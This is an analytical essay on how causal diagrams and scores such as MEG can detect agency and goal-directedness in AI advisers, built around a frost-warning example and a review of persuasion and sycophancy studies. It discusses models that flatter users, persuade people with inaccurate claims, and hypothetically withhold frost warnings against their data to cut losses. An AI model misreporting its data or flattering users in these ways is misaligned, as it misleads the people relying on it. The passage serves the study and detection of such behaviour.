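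The four experiments cover attitudes and action, but the main outcomes come from different people and different topics. An attitude to a policy isn't quite a belief in the sense of B, because whether somebody agrees with a policy depends on both what they expect it to do and what they want, which the belief node was meant to separate. The AI's effect on attitudes also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and a new round of donations showed no detectable effect.

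In the experiments, conversations with more checkable claims changed attitudes more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. If the same held for frost, a grower's belief would depend on how many checkable claims the model made and hardly at all on how often it was right. But nobody told the participants how accurate their partner was, so the experiments don't show how belief responds to a known record.

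Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured attitudes and actions together in two experiments with 14,779 people. AI systems tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 persuasion strategies in the second. Giving information about the issue was especially effective at changing attitudes but was the least effective strategy for getting signatures.

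I don't think a weak correlation between the measured attitude and action is enough to show that the diagram needs a direct arrow from the answer to the action, alongside the path through belief. We might expect a strong correlation if advice affected action only through the measured attitude.

The correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation from the published figures gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 versions and −0.60 to 0.79 for the 8 strategies, so the true relationship could be positive and fairly strong.

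Belief can also control action when average belief and average action don't move together. At a price of 1, a grower whose belief in frost rises from 0.01 to 0.08 still doesn't cover, while a grower whose belief rises only from 0.09 to 0.11 starts covering. The petition experiments show a similar pattern, since attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause and signatures came mostly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues prefer to explain this as a difference between persuading people and mobilising them, which would mean separate mechanisms, but their data fit either account.

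An experiment on the frost example could separate the two. After reading the model's answer, every participant would also see a sensor reading that is right 99.9% of the time. If the model answers "frost" and the sensor shows none, the probability of frost is only about 0.4%, so nobody who reasons correctly would cover at a price of 1. If participants still cover more often after the model's "frost" than after its "no frost", a well-founded belief can't explain the difference. If they report that frost is still likely, they trust the model too much, and the effect runs through B. If they report that frost is very unlikely but cover anyway, the diagram needs an arrow from A to H.

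### Changing what the model's answers lead to

To test the model, the experimenter replaces the user with a worker or simple program that follows a fixed protocol. The experimenter uses a notice in the prompt to explain the protocol and the costs, and to ask whether frost is coming. The table shows what three kinds of model would answer under five notices, assuming that a model reports what its data show when it has nothing to gain by doing otherwise.

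| Notice | Model that reports its data | Model that keeps losses low | Model that works out whether covering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 1, worker covers after "frost" | Follows the data | Follows the data | Follows the data |
| Price 20, worker covers after "frost" | Follows the data | Always "no frost" | Always "no frost" |
| Price 1, worker ignores the answer | Follows the data | Follows the data | Follows the data |
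| Price 20, worker ignores the answer | Follows the data | Follows the data | Always "no frost" |
| Price 1, worker covers after "no frost" | Follows the data | Opposite of the data | Follows the data |
| Label of the answer | Chance node | Decision | Chance node |

The right-hand column matters because people often ask a model what to do rather than what will happen. A good recommendation should depend on the price. A model that takes "Is frost coming?" to mean "Should the crop be covered?" will change its answer when covers become expensive, even if the worker ignores the answer. The model is doing a calculation that doesn't depend on how the result is used, but an experimenter who left out the notices about a worker who ignores the answer would label it a decision.

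The notice with the reversed protocol doesn't affect the labels, because an edge from M_H isn't terminal. But the notice is a useful check on a suspicious result. A model might answer "no frost" at a price of 20 only because high prices and advice against covering often appear together in text. No such association would lead it to report the opposite of its data.

The experimenter should do all of this with and without an instruction to keep losses low. If the answers change only when the instruction is given, they still count as decisions, but the result doesn't show what the model would do for a user who merely mentioned the price. Even without the instruction, a changed answer may come from the developer's standing instructions to be helpful. If the answers don't change, the experimenter should ask the model in a separate conversation what the worker will do after each answer, to check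 whether it understood the notice.

The version with retraining needs no notice. The developer trains some copies of the model on losses at a price of 1 and others at a price of 20, all with the same fixed worker, and compares the answers they give to the same weather data. The developer also trains copies at both prices with a worker who ignores the answers. Each copy provides only one observation of M_A, however many questions it answers, because two copies trained in the same way can differ by chance. A hundred answers from each of ten copies at each price would therefore be stronger evidence than ten thousand answers from one copy at each price.

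Developers could run simpler tests on their own records. If the model stays the same, any change in how users act on a given answer after a price rise must come from the users or their circumstances. When a new version is released, the developer can give both versions last year's questions and compare their answers without involving users.

### What existing work shows about models

Models' tendency to agree with the people they advise is well documented. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which chatbots went along with users even when those users described harmful or illegal behaviour. *Tailored to you* cites a comparison in which several models' advice was more sycophantic than crowdsourced human advice.

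MacDermott and colleagues use sycophancy to show how one might infer a goal from behaviour. If a language model adapts its answers to the user's political leanings, its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. But a fixed rule of agreeing with everybody would produce the same behaviour. To find out whether the agreement serves a purpose, a developer could train copies of the model with raters who reward blunt disagreement, or tell the model that the user will never see the answer.

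The persuasion experiments show how strongly instructions alone can change what a model writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to the debaters' message length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the systems' advantage over coached debaters disappeared. In the petition experiments, each strategy came from a different prompt. The researchers chose the aim and usually the method, so the models' success doesn't show that they would try to persuade anyone when simply asked for advice. It also doesn't show that they adapt to consequences, because the consequences of a signature or a donation never changed. The same set-up could test for adaptation if the experimenter kept the instruction to raise money for the charity but told the model, in some conversations, that the bonus would go to the charity whatever the participant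 decided.

MacDermott and colleagues leave measuring goal-directedness in language models and humans to future work, but they suggest some quantities to measure, including how well a system adapts. This can be expressed as regret, the gap between the system's result and the best it could have achieved. In the frost experiment at a price of 20, with a worker who covers after "frost", a model that reports its data loses 7.10 a night and the best possible model loses 3, so the reporting model's regret is 4.10. A model that withholds half its warnings at random loses 5.05, which removes half of the avoidable loss. Regret is more informative than the label "decision", which would apply equally to a model that withheld one warning in a hundred.

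They also suggest measuring coherence, meaning how similar a system's goals are across its decisions. A model might withhold frost warnings when covers are expensive and yet give the grain merchant the same forecast whether or not the merchant trades on it. An experiment on the frost warnings would then reveal a decision node, while an experiment on the grain forecasts would reveal a chance node, so one shouldn't extend a result for frost warnings to the model's other answers without testing them too.

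## Is there a fact about agency if the verdict depends on the diagram?

An experimenter can find out whether a model's answers or a user's actions respond to the price of covers. But someone has to choose the variables first, and that choice can change the verdict on agency even if everybody agrees on the data. Some researchers conclude that agency is always relative to a description, while others want it to be a property of the system itself.

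### Three labels for one thermometer

Kenton and colleagues accept that labels such as "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to the variables in a diagram. In their example, a workshop builds a thermometer from a designer's blueprint, and three modellers include different parts of the chain from the blueprint to a correct reading.

| Nodes in the diagram | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
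|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance node | Utility |
| Thermometer and reading | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Left out |

The modeller who draws all three nodes finds that the designer would change the blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. Only the response to the scale is terminal, because the designer cares about the workshop's convention only as a means to a correct temperature reading.

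The modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that a new scale would lead to a different thermometer. This doesn't conflict with the full diagram, because the thermometer's mechanism now includes the designer's choice as well as the workshop's. The modeller who leaves out the reading also correctly finds that the designer chooses a blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer.

None of the three has to withdraw an observation after seeing the other diagrams, but the diagrams aren't equally useful. Someone who wants the workshop to make different thermometers should talk to the designer, and a diagram without the blueprint doesn't show that.

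### Four conditions that depend on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. It divides an existing definition of agency into four conditions and argues that checking each one first requires a separate choice. The four choices make up a frame. The right-hand column applies the conditions to the frost example.

| Condition | Choice that the frame has to settle | The choice for a frost adviser |
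|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary is | Is the model part of the user's equipment or a separate system? |
| Source of action: the system's actions originate in it | Which causal variables to include | Does the answer have its own node? |
| Normativity: the system has a goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | Is covering after "frost" a way to limit losses or just a habit? |
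| Adaptivity: the system steers its behaviour towards the goal | Which changes in behaviour count | Does a new answer after a notice in the prompt count? |

They illustrate individuality with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, in a learning program built on a neural network, a modeller might count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the best policy can differ depending on that choice.

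For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about variables. For normativity, they mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. Someone could say its goal is to set the room to 20°C, and could even say a rock's goal is to roll downhill. Ruling out such empty goals requires a further principle, such as attributing a goal only when it helps to explain the behaviour.

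The argument is strong because it also rests on three other choices, which remain even after everyone agrees on the boundary. A critic might say that a different boundary just picks out a different system, which is no more puzzling than weighing a bucket with or without the water, but this objection addresses only the choice of boundary.

Still, the argument proves less than the title suggests. Abel and colleagues describe it as purely philosophical, and they offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Several of their claims are only that some systems, or many, get different verdicts in different frames. Other systems could still get the same verdict in every sensible frame. For example, when neither the user nor the model adapts, the frost diagram contains no agents, whether the modeller draws them as one node or two.

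Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but a choice isn't arbitrary just because someone has to make it. Kenton and colleagues' test settles two of the four choices because it defines what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. The broken thermostat fails the test because its setting doesn't respond to anything. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a good frame.

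### A property of the system or of the perspective?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This matters in practice because people use judgments about agency to decide who is responsible for something and, together with judgments about consciousness, whose interests matter. It would be strange if a being's moral claims depended on how someone drew the causal diagram.

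They propose to look at how a system processes information. If I is the input and R is the output, there are three classes:

- Class I systems only scale the input and add noise: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + noise. They have no memory.
- Class II systems transform the input so that nobody could recover it from the output, but the rule T stays the same: R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise. They can have memory.
- Class III systems also change their rule in response to their own output: R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).

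A system belongs to the highest class of processing it contains. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III isn't enough.

They don't classify an adviser and its user, but their equations can be applied to the frost example. A frozen model that starts a new conversation every night is in Class II, because it reduces a lot of weather data to one word and its rule never changes. If the developer keeps retraining the model on ratings of its past answers, the model and its training together are in Class III. A grower who trusts the model less after losing a crop is also in Class III.

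So the criterion rules out the frozen model, as the causal test usually does. But the system's class depends on whether its boundary includes the training, and Kagan and colleagues note that boundaries are fuzzy when one system operates inside another. We also learn little about the pair from the criterion, because any pair that includes a human contains Class III processing. This is true even when a worker follows a fixed protocol with a frozen model, a case where the causal test finds no agents.

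The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what counts as memory. They put the ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received, in Class II because the law that governs its resistance stays the same. When they add two slowly changing quantities that adjust how strongly the device reacts, they put the result in Class III. But those quantities also follow fixed equations, so someone who treated them as further memory would put the device in Class II.

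A language model that reads its own earlier answers raises the same question. The model applies a fixed rule and is in Class II if the conversation counts as memory, but it is in Class III if the conversation counts as part of the rule. A modeller faces the same choice with a notice in the prompt, so applying the criterion still requires choosing a frame.

Kagan and colleagues have a better point about capacity. A good poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency because the body can't carry out its intentions. MacDermott and colleagues, in their post on agency and causality, use "agency" differently. If a man's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a diagram of sprinkler and grass, though he may have it relative to a diagram that includes walking around the garden. Likewise, it is a fact about a grower whose covers have blown away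 that the grower makes no decision in the frost diagram, and also a fact that the grower would respond to the price if somebody returned the covers.

Relative facts can be objective in other fields. A passenger seated on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. Speed is still more than a matter of perspective, because a rule converts one figure into the other. The objection to letting agency depend on the diagram would be much stronger if no such rule connected different diagrams of the same system.

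### Can almost anything be an agent?

A modeller who is free to choose any variables might find agents in unlikely places. The frost diagrams start with nodes, such as the answer and the action, that already match the likely decision-makers. A modeller with only satellite pictures of the farm might instead give each square metre a node that records whether a cover lies on it. No node would represent the grower, because the grower moves from square to square.

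When covers become expensive, squares that used to be covered on frosty nights stay bare. They would stop responding to the price if covering them did not affect the losses. Each square in the field therefore passes both checks for a terminal edge, and Algorithm 2 returns a single agent made of hundreds of patches of ground. The squares mark places where the grower makes decisions, but the diagram does not show that a person is involved. The neighbour's car park contains no decisions, because nothing there responds to the losses.

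Manufactured objects are harder to rule out as agents. The company that makes the covers would have used thicker fabric if frosts were more severe. If the modeller leaves out the company but includes the process that produced the covers, fabric thickness is a decision and crop survival is its utility. Almost any object designed for a purpose could pass the test in the same way, though a rock that happens to fit a pipe still fails. The test can therefore separate purpose from accident, but it doesn't reliably distinguish agents from things agents made.

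A language model is also made by people, so a sceptic might say that its "decisions" are really the developer's. Adding a node for the developer's choice of settings helps to check this. In the thermometer example, adding a node for the blueprint moves the decision from the thermometer to the blueprint, because the workshop doesn't adapt to a new temperature scale unless the designer changes the blueprint. Adding the developer's settings needn't move the decision away from the language model. If an automatic process retrains the model on each season's losses, its answers adapt to a new price even if the developer does nothing.

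### The user and the model as a system

Some researchers think that the whole arrangement is the right thing to examine. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapt Kenton and colleagues' definition into three conditions for what they call functional agency:

- The system uses information from its environment to choose actions that serve an objective.
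- It represents how actions are related to outcomes.
- When that relationship changes, it adapts its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

Functional agency comes in degrees. A thermostat reacts to temperature but has no outcome model and doesn't adapt. Miehling and colleagues say language models adapt to the context of a conversation but represent only correlations between prompts and responses. They rank humans highest because people can imagine alternatives and change how they learn. A model that used a notice to work out that "no frost" was the cheapest answer would seem to deserve a higher grade than the one they give language models.

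Their main claim is that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even if its parts don't. The farm employee who earns a bonus for following a model's ratings is a good example. The ratings represent how each crop will do, the employee plants the crops, and retraining adapts the ratings when the soil changes. Together, the employee and the model meet all three conditions with the harvest as the objective, but neither does alone. A grower who wants a good harvest, however, meets the conditions without the model.

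The requirement to maintain or improve performance is useful here, because it rules out a farm whose employee always plants the lowest-rated crop.

Their view still depends on a choice of frame. They treat the user as part of the system and other people as part of the environment, but give no test for where to draw the line. In their terms, an agent is a language model with tools for acting on the world, and tools themselves have no agency. A model that only answers one question about frost looks more like a tool, in which case the "system" is just a person using a tool. They support their claim with mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience that might produce agency in a group, but offer no experiment to determine when a particular group has it.

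### What different diagrams have to agree on

A verdict about agency can depend on the diagram without being arbitrary, because two diagrams of the same system must not contradict each other about what happens when somebody changes it. If the grower stops covering when the price rises, a diagram with separate nodes shows this response in the user's rule, and a merged diagram shows it in the joint rule. A diagram that predicted no change in covering would be wrong. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise by comparing the effects of interventions before and after merging.

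Frames can then be better or worse. A diagram that merges the user's approval with the model's answer needn't make any false predictions, but it hides the model's pursuit of approval. A diagram with separate nodes shows that pursuit and can also be used to answer the questions the merged one answers, so it is the better choice for anyone worried about flattery. Abel and colleagues mention the similar idea of choosing frames by how well they predict or explain.

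Adding detail to a diagram does not always improve the verdict on agency. Suppose a modeller adds an ordinary node for everything the grower might learn, including the price, the frost rate and the model's record. The way the grower turns this information into an action may then never change. If so, no mechanism responds to anything, and the test finds no decisions. It would also find none in a diagram of the grower's brain cells whose only mechanisms were laws of physics.

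So we can't require all descriptions to agree on which mechanisms respond, because what counts as a mechanism can differ between them. They only have to agree on how behaviour changes with circumstances. "If covers cost 9 and the grower knows it, the crop stays uncovered" is true whether a description treats the price as a value or as part of a mechanism. Calling the action a decision summarises many such facts, given a choice about what to hold fixed.

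These facts are enough for predicting or controlling an advisory system, since people can state them without settling what an agent is. They may not be enough for someone who wants agency to determine moral status, because that requires a reason to prefer one frame for moral purposes. Neither the causal test nor Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy gives such a reason.

### Scores instead of labels

The trouble may come from asking a yes-or-no question. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a decision by assuming it serves a certain goal than by guessing at random.

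The modeller first names a possible decision D and a utility U. For each level of success, the method finds the most random policy that reaches that level, so that it assumes nothing else about the decision-maker. If there is only one decision, these policies have the form

P(d | s) ∝ exp(β E[U | d, s]),

where s is what the decision-maker sees and β sets how strongly the policy favours better options. The score uses the β that best predicts the actual behaviour:

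MEG = max over β of E[ln P(d | s)] + ln(number of options).

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts reliable failure as evidence of a goal too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases.

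With MEG, the modeller doesn't have to sort variables into values and mechanisms, as Kenton and colleagues' method requires. But the modeller still has to specify what counts as the decision, and the score can change a lot depending on that choice. The figures below come from applying the formula to the frost example, with low losses as the goal, a price of 1 and a grower who always follows the answer.

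| What the modeller names as the decision | What the decision-maker appears to see | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Covering, in the diagram with the answer | The answer | 0.69 |
| Covering, in the diagram without the answer | The frost itself | 0.19 |
| Answer and covering as one node | The frost itself | 0.19 |

The behaviour is identical in all three rows. In the split diagram, the grower always makes the best choice after an answer, so the score is as high as it can be. In the merged diagrams, the pair seems to see the frost and still get it wrong on one night in ten, so it looks much less determined to limit the losses.

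The score also depends on the conditions of measurement. At a price of 1, a worker who follows a protocol to cover after "frost" behaves just like the grower and also scores 0.69. At a price of 9, the grower never covers and still scores 0.69, while the worker's score falls to 0.36. Measuring only at a price of 1 therefore can't distinguish the two, but measuring at both prices can. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate real goals from apparent ones, but they leave this to future work.

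The modeller also has to name the target. If the exact utility is unknown, the method can search all utilities that depend on a chosen set of variables. If that set includes the decision itself, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. In a frost adviser, that text is the only thing the model directly controls, so the modeller has to choose variables that the text affects, such as ratings or losses. The score may be misleadingly low if the modeller overlooks the variable that matters.

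A high score doesn't identify the final goal either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, and nothing else connects the decision to the target, the decision scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. In the thermometer example, the blueprint would score at least as high for the thermometer as for a correct reading. Like the modeller who left out the reading, someone using only the score could mistake the thermometer for the designer's goal.

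Looking inside a system might reduce the modeller's role. If researchers could work out the algorithm a neural network has learned, they might be able to tell which variables it is trying to affect. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues considered this kind of research to be at an early stage, but they hoped to apply their measure to a network's internal states. For a frost adviser, that might reveal whether the network represents the farm's losses or only the weather. Researchers would still have to decide whether the grower is part of the system they are measuring.
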